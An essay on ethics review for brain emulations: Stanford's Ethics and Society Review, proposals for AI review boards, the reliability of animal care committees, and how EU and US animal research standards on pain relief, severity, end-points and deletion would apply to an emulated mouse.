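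Emulation review could develop in the same way, with guidelines first and funding conditions later. Stem cell committees may already consider whether brain tissue grown in a dish could become conscious, which is a similar question. But embryo research was politically controversial, which probably gave scientists a strong reason to adopt their own rules, and brain emulation has attracted far less attention. There is also very little information about how stem cell committees work in practice, so their spread is not evidence that they review research well.

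More is known about Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, explain that existing review boards protect the people who take part in a study and often decline to consider wider harm to society. Checklists and drop-in sessions reach only researchers who choose to use them. Stanford therefore attached its review to money. A large AI grant programme at the university does not release funds until the applicants have completed the process:

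1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, setting out its main risks to society and how the research design will reduce them.
2. The grant programme judges scientific merit as usual and passes on the proposals it wants to fund.
3. A panel of faculty members from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reads those proposals and sends comments.
4. The researchers reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is ready to make a recommendation to the programme.

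In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals. It went back at least once to the researchers behind all the large proposals and 29% of the smaller "seed" grants. In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small. The final paper's abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77% for the 58% figure, which would fit about 26 respondents. The researchers were also reporting their own impressions, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review.

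The scheme has lasted, which is some evidence that researchers tolerate it. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. When the panel thinks no feasible precaution is enough for the level of risk, it explains why to the team and informs the funder. Stanford University (2023) reports that several major technology companies are using the review as a model.

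Stanford's panel looks for harm to people and society, so its form would need another question about whether an emulated mouse could be in pain. Otherwise the design suits emulations well, because the review comes before the work starts and covers every applicant, including those who see no problem with their project. In advice to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI suggests that adding one or two reviewers to an existing grant panel may take less time than setting up a separate process. A funder that receives one emulation proposal a year could add reviewers in the same way.

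Funders will probably have more influence over mouse emulations than they have had over fly emulations, because few organisations can afford to image a whole mouse brain. If funders attach a condition to the first complete map of a mouse brain, it could apply to many of the emulations that people later build from that map.

### Proposals for AI review boards

In 2019, the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed broader oversight of cutting-edge AI research by committees modelled on animal care and stem cell committees. The Next Web reprinted their *Aeon* essay as *Here’s why AI deserves the same rights as animals* (2019). They expected AI with roughly the mental sophistication of a mouse or dog to arrive before anything humanlike. Unlike a humanlike android, such a system might be unable to tell anyone that it was suffering. AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists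 and interested community members would sit on the committees and weigh the risks to the AI against the benefits of the research.

Basl and Schwitzgebel thought such committees would probably approve all the AI research then being done. They still wanted the committees set up, because protections for human and animal subjects had come only after serious abuses. Basl said in Northeastern University's *Does artificial intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?* that people usually wait for "an ethical catastrophe" before they write rules.

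AI has not developed in quite the order Basl and Schwitzgebel expected, since the best-known systems can talk at length about themselves. An emulated mouse fits their original worry better than a chatbot does, because it could suffer without being able to say so. It might also count as conscious under more theories. On the views that Basl and Schwitzgebel call "conservative", consciousness may require a brain much like a mammal's in its low-level structure. Most AI would not meet that requirement, but an accurate mouse emulation might, unless living cells were also required.

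The philosopher Gary Comstock returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?*, a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He asks whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, should have the kind of protection that review boards give to people and animals. He sorts minds into five levels: insensate creatures such as sponges, the merely sentient, "far-persons" such as dogs and pigs, "near-persons" such as great apes and elephants, and persons. A far-person has a unified point of view, a short span of memory and anticipation, concepts, the ability to learn causes and relearn them when they change, and sentience. Comstock credits Claude with all of these except sentience and concludes that it doesn't need a review board for now.

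Comstock denies sentience because of a "considered hunch" that pain requires organic material. Comstock argues that pain informs a body about damage to itself, so in a system with no body to regulate, such signals would not be about anything. This is a good argument about Claude but a weaker one about an emulated mouse in a virtual body. If the emulation included hunger, body temperature and injury, its signals would be about those states, even if the states were also simulated. Comstock could reply that a simulated body has no real survival at stake. That may be right, but a committee could not assume it, and Comstock accepts that the question is open.

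### How well committees decide

Committees that review animal research often disagree with one another. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, asked 50 randomly selected IACUCs for three animal behaviour protocols each had recently reviewed. A second committee in the study then reviewed each protocol from scratch. The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. Reviewers judged 61% of the 150 protocols hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

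The lack of any relation may partly reflect how rarely committees refuse anything. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees in the study had approved 98% of their own protocols. If that rate held for these 150, the original committees had turned down only about three, which is far too few to test whether other committees would turn down the same ones. Unclear passages that a home committee could have asked the researcher about may account for some of the 61% figure, but it still suggests that committees approve a good deal of work that outsiders would question.

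In *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, Varga (2013) reviewed 19 studies of animal care committees and noted that Plous and Herzog's reviewers disagreed significantly about every aspect of the protocols except the pain they expected the animals to feel. Pain was also the only aspect for which the reviewers had detailed categories. In an earlier study, Rebecca Dresser gave four invented protocols to 32 US committees. The committees generally agreed that the researchers should do more to limit pain, but agreed less about how to judge whether the use of animals was justified.

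Membership is another concern. Hansen and colleagues found that animal researchers made up 67% of the members and 93% of the chairs on the committees of 21 leading US research institutions. People with no tie to the institution made up 10% of the members. At least one of the team worked for the campaign group PETA, but their numbers come from official rosters. Sweden requires laypeople and outside animal welfare experts to make up half of each committee, and Australia requires them to make up a third.

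More recent research points to the same weaknesses. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies published between 2012 and 2024. Committee members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to animals, but transcripts and documents showed that they discussed replacement only occasionally. They talked about harms more than benefits and rarely weighed the two against each other in detail. Some members said they examined a project less closely because they trusted the applicant's expertise or because a funder had already approved it.

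Minutes from 1989 to 2000 show that Swedish committees approved the great majority of applications, but 18.1% only after changes, most of which reduced the harm to animals. Varga nevertheless concludes that "we know almost nothing" about how well committees protect animals overall, which gives some support to Chomanski's doubts about ethics boards. A voluntary committee would be wise to focus on reducing harm, which existing committees do fairly well, and to write down its criteria for everything else.

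### A procedure for emulations

Review should begin before the first run, with a form that asks for facts:

1. Which species does the emulation copy, and does it include the whole brain or only part of it?
2. Where did the data come from, and who approved the work on living animals?
3. Does the model include neuromodulators, opioid receptors, learning and a body, or only neurons and their connections?
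4. How closely does its internal activity match recordings from real animals?
5. Will the team simulate injury, hunger, fear or anything else that a real animal would avoid, and in how many runs?
6. Who will be able to copy or run the emulation?

If review fails at this stage, it will probably be because researchers overlooked the problem. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* cites evidence that researchers are generally poor at identifying ethics issues in their own work. The form therefore has no question about whether the project raises any. A team that thinks its emulation feels nothing can still answer all six questions accurately.

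The chair and a modeller could then screen the forms. Brown University's committee sends most protocols to a single designated member and saves its meetings for those that need full review. The same system would work here. Partial models and current fly emulations would be exempt. One member could approve a whole-brain mouse emulation that only explores a virtual cage, but the full committee would review a plan to simulate injury in a whole-brain mouse emulation that models the chemistry of pain.

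Screening will fail if screeners rely on how lifelike an emulation looks, because a good body model can hide a poor brain model, as Carboncopies argued about Eon's fly. A screener might also make the worse mistake of exempting a brain emulation with no body, because it does nothing anyone can see, even though its pain circuits are fully active. Screeners should therefore give more weight to the answers about chemistry and internal activity than to behaviour.

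A full committee of seven might consist of a neuroscientist who studies pain in the species, a computational neuroscientist, a laboratory animal veterinarian, a consciousness researcher, an ethicist and two members of the public. The main danger is that people who build emulations will dominate it, as animal researchers dominate IACUCs. The field is so small that they would also be reviewing their friends' work. Several universities could share one committee, which would make it easier to find members who don't work with the applicants and would give the committee enough cases to learn from. Some lay members in the studies that Milford and colleagues reviewed felt excluded from discussions, so the chair could collect everyone's written comments before the experts speak.

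The committee could approve the plan, ask for changes or more information, or refuse. It should give written reasons under fixed headings, with defined categories for the severity of the simulated harm and for the strength of the evidence that the emulation could feel it. Given the record of IACUCs, the likely failure is approval by default, especially once a grant has been awarded. It would help to decide before the funder releases the money, and to send a sample of decisions, with names removed, to another committee to see whether it agrees. If the committees often disagree, their criteria need revising.

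Monitoring has to allow for how much more easily software can be changed than an animal. A programmer can add receptors over a weekend to a model that the committee exempted because it had none. Stanford reviews its projects again once a year, which is too infrequent to catch such changes promptly. The team should submit a new form whenever an answer on the old one changes, and the software could count runs automatically and alert the committee when the total passes the approved number. Neuralink lets employees report welfare concerns to its committee anonymously, and an emulation laboratory should too, because a colleague may be the first to notice an unreported change.

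The records should identify the version of the emulation, the starting state, the number of runs, what the team simulated and why the committee allowed it. Software can log most of this with little effort. But outsiders may never see the records, and after ten years they could know as little about these committees as they do about stem cell committees. An annual public summary could give the number of projects, refusals and runs with simulated harm without revealing any code.

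### Companies and hobbyists

Voluntary review doesn't cover companies that decline it, which could now include Eon Systems, the company with the most ambitious plans. In March 2026 Eon announced that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and uploads, which it expected to share for comment in the "medium-term future". It appears not to have published the framework by early December, and its technical account of the fly doesn't mention any ethics review.

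A fidelity framework would help reviewers check a team's claims about its emulation, even though it isn't an ethics policy. It could also make those claims more honest. A company has a reason to call its emulated mouse highly accurate when selling it to drug developers and crude when facing review. Using one published measure for both purposes would make it hard to claim both. For that to work, people outside the company would need a say in the measure, and Eon has invited academic and industry groups to collaborate.

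Eon is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public benefit against profit. The board could therefore pay for independent review without showing that it increases returns. The board isn't required to do this, but investors could make review a condition of funding, and a drug company could ask for it before buying.

Hobbyists have no board, funder or journal, so only the supplier of the data is in a position to influence them. It is too late to do this for flies, because the data is already public. FlyWire releases its published data under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. The electron microscope images behind the map carry the same type of licence, according to FlyWire's terms of service. Neither the licence nor FlyWire's principles contain any condition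 about welfare or emulation. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so FlyWire could not add a condition to copies that people already have. A newer map of a fly's brain and nerve cord is also free online, according to FlyWire's *The BANC*.

The non-commercial term gives FlyWire slightly more influence over companies. A business that wants to sell a product based on the data may need separate permission, and FlyWire could ask for ethical review in return. How much control this gives is uncertain, because the term restricts only commercial use and some company research may count as non-commercial. Copyright may also protect a table of synapse counts only weakly, since the table is mostly facts.

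Providers have more control over data they haven't published. Before using unpublished neurons in a paper, members of FlyWire must get the agreement of every laboratory that made more than 10% of the edits to them, and they may not share information with anyone who hasn't accepted its principles. These rules are meant to protect scientific credit, but they also show that a data provider can attach conditions to access and that researchers will accept them. The provider of a future mouse brain map could ask users to register and to get review before simulating pain in a whole-brain emulation.

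Slow or difficult registration could push some researchers back to living mice, so the provider should automatically give access to anyone who accepts the terms, and involve a committee only when a user plans to simulate harm. A hobbyist could still ignore the terms or get a copy from someone else. That matters little for a fly model, but voluntary terms may no longer be enough by the time a home computer can run a detailed emulation of a whole mouse brain.

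## Applying animal research standards to an emulation

A committee that agrees to review an experiment on an emulated mouse needs standards to judge it by, and the obvious starting point is the standards for living mice. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2018) suggests that "something like the three Rs" might guide research on some kinds of digital creatures. But Bostrom warns against applying the animal rules unchanged, since digital minds may differ from animals in ways that make it harder to treat them well in some respects and easier in others. Bostrom also considers uncertainty about whether a program can feel anything a reason to take precautions, especially those that require few resources.

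Articles 14 to 17 of the European Union's Directive cover pain relief, severity, reuse and what happens to an animal at the end of a procedure. Annex VIII explains how to rate severity. In the United States, 9 CFR 2.31 lists what an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC) must establish before it approves a study. This regulation doesn't apply to laboratory mice, but the PHS Policy has similar criteria that do.

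To see how these standards would work, suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug relieves pain. It could inject 40 living mice with an irritant that causes moderate pain, give half of them the drug and watch each mouse for 30 minutes, totaling 20 mouse-hours. Instead it proposes 10,000 runs of an emulated mouse, each lasting 30 simulated minutes, totaling 5,000 simulated hours. The emulation runs at 100 times real speed, so the runs take 50 hours on one machine. The emulation covers the whole brain, including the chemistry of pain, and there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient.

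### Counting the subjects

The Directive requires researchers to use as few animals as they can without compromising the project, and the US regulation requires them to justify the number. It is clear what to count when the animals are living mice, but with an emulation, whether the company has reduced the number depends on which unit it counts.

| Unit | Living design | Emulated design | Change |
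|---|---|---|---|
| Living mice in the experiment | 40 | 0 | None used |
| Sessions or runs | 40 | 10,000 | 250 times as many |
| Hours of mouse or simulated time | 20 | 5,000 | 250 times as many |
| Hours of mouse or machine time | 20 | 50 | 2.5 times as many |
| Hours, if all runs are identical and count only once | 20 | 0.5 | One-fortieth as many |

Counting living mice is the right way to tell whether switching to an emulation spares mice, as long as the count includes a fair share of those used to build and check the emulation. The count does not measure the emulation's welfare.

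Machine time is a poor measure because it depends on the computer's speed. On a computer ten times faster, the same runs would take 5 hours instead of 50, and the company could report less than the 20 mouse-hours of the living design, even though every simulated injury would last as many simulated minutes as before. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, notes that digital minds might experience time very differently from us, and nobody knows how long a run would feel to an emulated mouse. Simulated time is still the better guess, because it tracks how much neural activity each run contains. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers counting computations as one way to measure that scale, but this has the same weakness as machine time, since more efficient code would lower the total.

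The last row of the table depends on a philosophical dispute about how much repeated experiences matter. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent imagines emulating the same happy life many times in identical runs. One view is that the repeats add no value, perhaps because identical runs amount to a single experience. A weaker view is that they add less value than the same number of different lives would. Kent is drawn to the weaker view. He sees little reason to care whether the runs happen at once or one after another, and argues that tiny differences between them shouldn't matter much either. The company could use this argument to claim that 10,000 nearly identical painful runs are hardly worse than one.

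A committee shouldn't accept that claim. Some of Kent's reasons apply only to good lives. One is that it seems unfair to give one person many lives and others none. Bostrom argued in *Quantity of experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If he is right, copying an emulation in pain creates more pain. The company also has little use for identical runs. A deterministic program gives the same result whenever it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs, so the team can save a record of one run and consult it again. The US regulation already requires researchers to state in writing that they are not unnecessarily duplicating earlier experiments.

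Even runs that differ may add little. If every run copies the same mouse, the company learns a great deal about that mouse and not much about mice in general. Suppose it emulates $m$ mice and runs each one $n$ times. The variance of its estimate of the average response is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much mice differ from one another and $\sigma_w^2$ how much one mouse's response varies between runs. With a single mouse, more runs shrink only the second term. If both kinds of variation equal 1, the total is 1.01 after 100 runs and 1.0001 after 10,000, so the last 9,900 runs are almost worthless for this purpose. The committee should ask for copies of more mice, or far fewer runs.

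Cutting the study to 100 runs would also make the switch from mice to an emulation easier to justify morally. At 10,000 runs, or 250 for each mouse replaced, the switch reduces expected suffering only if the emulation has less than a 0.4% chance of feeling pain as a mouse does. At 100 runs, that threshold rises to 40%.

The company might have a better reason for a large number of runs, such as testing 250 different drugs with 40 runs each. The total would still be 5,000 simulated hours, but each drug would take 20 hours, the same as in the living design. The committee could then ask why the company needs 20 new untreated runs for every drug. If the company saved one set of 20 and compared every drug with it, it would need 5,020 runs instead of 10,000.

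A protocol should give the number of runs, the number of animals copied, and the simulated hours at each level of severity. Simulated hours are the best single measure of possible harm.

### Pain relief

Article 14 requires anaesthesia unless it is inappropriate, and painkillers or another suitable method to keep pain to a minimum. In deciding whether anaesthesia is inappropriate, reviewers may consider whether it would be more traumatic than the procedure or would defeat the purpose of the study. Even so, researchers must use anaesthesia when they inflict a serious injury that may cause severe pain. The US regulation lets researchers withhold pain relief only for scientific reasons that they give in writing, and only for as long as necessary.

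Pain relief should be easier to give to an emulation than to an animal. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* describes a talk in which Sandberg proposed virtual painkillers for virtual mice. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes his claim that they could be "way better than real painkillers", because a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. They would require no injection and have no side effects unless the programmer modelled them, so a team could rarely argue that relief would be worse than the procedure.

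A study of memory or vision should therefore leave out pain by default. In a parallel debate about living animals, *No Pain, No Gain?* defends genetically "disenhancing" most research animals. But as Ars Technica points out, pain may not be an animal's only source of suffering. An emulated mouse with no pain system might still feel fear.

The company needs the pain system for its study, but it can compare the new drug with an established painkiller so that every run includes treatment. It can also stop each run as soon as it has the data. Article 14 similarly requires researchers to minimise suffering once they have achieved the purpose of a procedure. If the first 12 minutes of each run provide enough data, 10,000 runs take 2,000 simulated hours instead of 5,000.

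### Hiding pain without relieving it

A drug that paralyses a mouse stops it struggling but doesn't stop the pain. Article 14(3) of EU Directive 2010/63/EU therefore forbids giving an animal a drug that stops or restricts it from showing pain unless it also receives adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. The US regulation also bans paralytics without anaesthesia.

A team could easily make this mistake with an emulation, perhaps without meaning to. If an emulated mouse had an interface between brain and body like the one in Eon's fly, a programmer could set the connections for flinching and writhing to zero. The virtual mouse would sit quietly while the activity in its brain model stayed much the same. Training the body's controllers to produce calmer movements could have the same effect. So could adjusting the model until it no longer triggers a stopping rule based only on behaviour.

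The committee should require evidence that pain relief works inside the model. A virtual painkiller should change activity in the circuits that respond to injury much as a real one does in living mice. It should also change what the emulation learns. In the chamber test for pain, an emulated mouse whose pain the virtual drug has already relieved should not learn to prefer the place where it receives a local anaesthetic. A programmer could get the same result by blocking learning, so reviewers need both kinds of evidence.

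The ban on hiding pain in animal research can be applied to emulations almost word for word. A team should not suppress the signs of pain in an emulation unless it has shown that it is also reducing the activity that causes them.

### Severity limits

Under Article 15, reviewers classify each procedure as non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe. Non-recovery means the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes. Annex VIII bases the rating on the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience after the team has done what it can to reduce them. A procedure that causes moderate pain is rated moderate if the pain is short-lived and severe if it is long-lasting.

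In the company's study, each run starts from the same saved state and has no memory of the others. Each involves 30 minutes of moderate pain, so its rating is moderate whether there are 40 runs or 10,000. The number of runs belongs in the harm-benefit analysis. But if the company kept one emulation running through all 10,000 tests, that emulation would go through 5,000 simulated hours of pain, or about 208 days, and the committee should rate the procedure as severe. Annex VIII lists "cumulative suffering within a procedure" among the factors, so the committee can already distinguish the two designs under the existing rule.

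Article 15 also normally forbids severe pain that is likely to last and "cannot be ameliorated". Read literally, this limit might never apply to an emulation, because someone can always stop the program. The committee should therefore ask what the team plans to do. If the plan is to leave an emulation in severe pain for simulated weeks, being able to stop the program shouldn't make that acceptable.

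Rating severity needs new evidence, since a virtual face or posture may reflect the animation more than the brain. The best available measure is probably how closely the model's activity matches recordings from living mice at a known level of pain. Researchers can measure activity associated with pain without knowing whether the emulation feels it. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint prompted by Eon's fly, therefore overstates the case when it argues that emulation makes digital suffering measurable. Researchers can still use the activity to estimate how bad the pain would be if the emulation does feel it.

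An inaccurate emulation could also be worse off than a living mouse. If a team copied the circuits that carry pain but left out the opioids that dampen it, simulated pain might last longer than real pain. In his talk, Sandberg cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who warned in 2003 that the first conscious machines might suffer because of their own defects. When the team doesn't know how an omission affects pain, the committee should choose the higher rating.

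### Humane end-points

A humane end-point is a sign, agreed in advance, at which researchers stop an experiment or kill an animal before its suffering gets worse. For a living mouse, the sign might be weight loss or a hunched posture. An emulation needs a sign based on its internal activity, such as its pain circuits staying above a set level of activity for a set number of simulated seconds.

The software has to apply the end-point itself because, at 100 times real speed, a simulated minute passes in 0.6 seconds, and a person watching the screen would react too late. The team could set the end-point's level with a small pilot, an approach to refinement that the National Academies' *Humane Endpoints for Animals in Pain* discusses for living animals. The team might start with ten short runs and a weak stimulus, then report the results to the committee before asking for more runs.

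Stopping an emulation can mean pausing or deleting it. The US regulation requires painless killing of a living animal in severe or chronic pain that nobody can relieve. Article 17 requires killing an animal at the end of a procedure if it is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain. Pausing an emulation should stop any pain straight away, but restarting it from the saved file will restart the pain. The team should delete or lock files saved during painful states and keep ordinary records of the activity for analysis.

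### Copying, restoring and deleting

Article 16 allows researchers to reuse an animal if its earlier procedures were no worse than moderate, it has fully recovered, the next procedure is not severe, and a vet who has considered the animal's lifetime experience advises that reuse is acceptable. It makes a limited exception for one earlier severe procedure. The US regulation generally allows each animal only one major operation from which it recovers. These rules limit the cumulative harm to each animal, though reuse can reduce the number of animals used in an experiment.

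Restoring an emulation from a file saved before an injury removes every effect of the injury, including the memory, so the next run doesn't carry the burden that Article 16 addresses. But the earlier run still happened, and the company must count its 30 minutes. If the team keeps some of the changes, such as a learned fear of the test chamber or a greater sensitivity to pain, Article 16 makes sense as written and the committee should apply it.

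Deleting an emulation is hard to compare with an animal's death. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and irreversibly ends experience and identity. An emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup has only a "partial death", losing the memories formed since that backup. BioEdge asks whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies exist, and whether repeatedly deleting copies respects its dignity.

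For an emulated mouse, a committee can largely leave these questions open. Research rules mostly control how a laboratory mouse dies, and they allow painless killing at the end of an approved study. If the company pauses a run before deleting it, the deletion should cause no pain, and the starting state remains. The emulation loses at most the memory of half an hour, much of it unpleasant. A committee should worry much more about starting 10,000 painful runs than about ending them.

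The rules on killing suggest one useful check. Annex IV of the Directive requires staff to make sure that an animal is dead, for instance by confirming that its circulation has permanently stopped. An emulation may have copies in backups, on rented servers and on a colleague's laptop, so a team that promises to delete a painful state should have to show that it has found every copy.

### Housing and quality of life

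The Directive requires suitable housing, food, water and care, daily checks, and as few restrictions as possible on an animal's ability to meet its natural needs. Rules on cage size, ventilation and sterile surgical instruments have no purpose in a simulation. But if the emulation includes hunger, sleep or social behaviour, depriving it of food, rest or company might matter.

Sandberg suggested that virtual environments might be too boring and need improvement. The worst case may be a brain model with no body or surroundings, since every living mouse has some sensation. Isolation could also matter. Annex VIII rates short-term solitary caging of adult mice from sociable strains as mild, but prolonged complete isolation of social species as severe.

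The easiest precaution is to switch the emulation off between tests. If left running at 100 times real speed for a 12-hour night, it goes through 50 simulated days. Checking it once per simulated day would mean a check about every 14 minutes, so software would have to do this too. Enriching the virtual cage would be worthwhile only if an experiment needs long runs.

### What applies to a future mouse and to today's flies

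The table compares the company's mouse emulation with current models built on the fly connectome.

| Standard | Future mouse emulation | Today's fly models |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest subjects | Needs a new measure, mainly simulated hours at each severity | Runs are countable, but the number has no known bearing on welfare |
| No unnecessary duplication | Carries over | Saves computing time only |
| Pain relief | Carries over, with evidence from inside the model | No meaning |
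| No hiding of pain | Carries over | No meaning |
| Severity limits | Categories carry over, but the signs of pain need a new measure | No meaning |
| Humane end-points | Need a new measure and automatic stopping | No meaning |
| Limits on reuse | Carry over if memories or other effects remain | No meaning without lasting effects |
| Housing | Applies only to needs that the model includes | No meaning |
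| Sterile surgery | No meaning | No meaning |
| Painless killing | Needs a new measure, proof that no copies remain | No meaning |

Most of these standards have no meaning for the flies because the models lack the features the standards are about, such as lasting memories in which harm could build up or the chemistry a virtual painkiller could act on. A committee could fill in a severity form for Eon's fly, but it would have no evidence for its answers.

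*The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) argues that accurate insect emulations may have some form of consciousness and would offer an early opportunity to develop ethical guidelines for emulated minds. Today's models are far less accurate than that, but teams emulating flies could try out the record-keeping used in animal research, for example by logging runs and saved states. Limits on reuse could be the first standard to matter for emulated flies, once a model can learn from a simulated injury and carry the effects into its next run.
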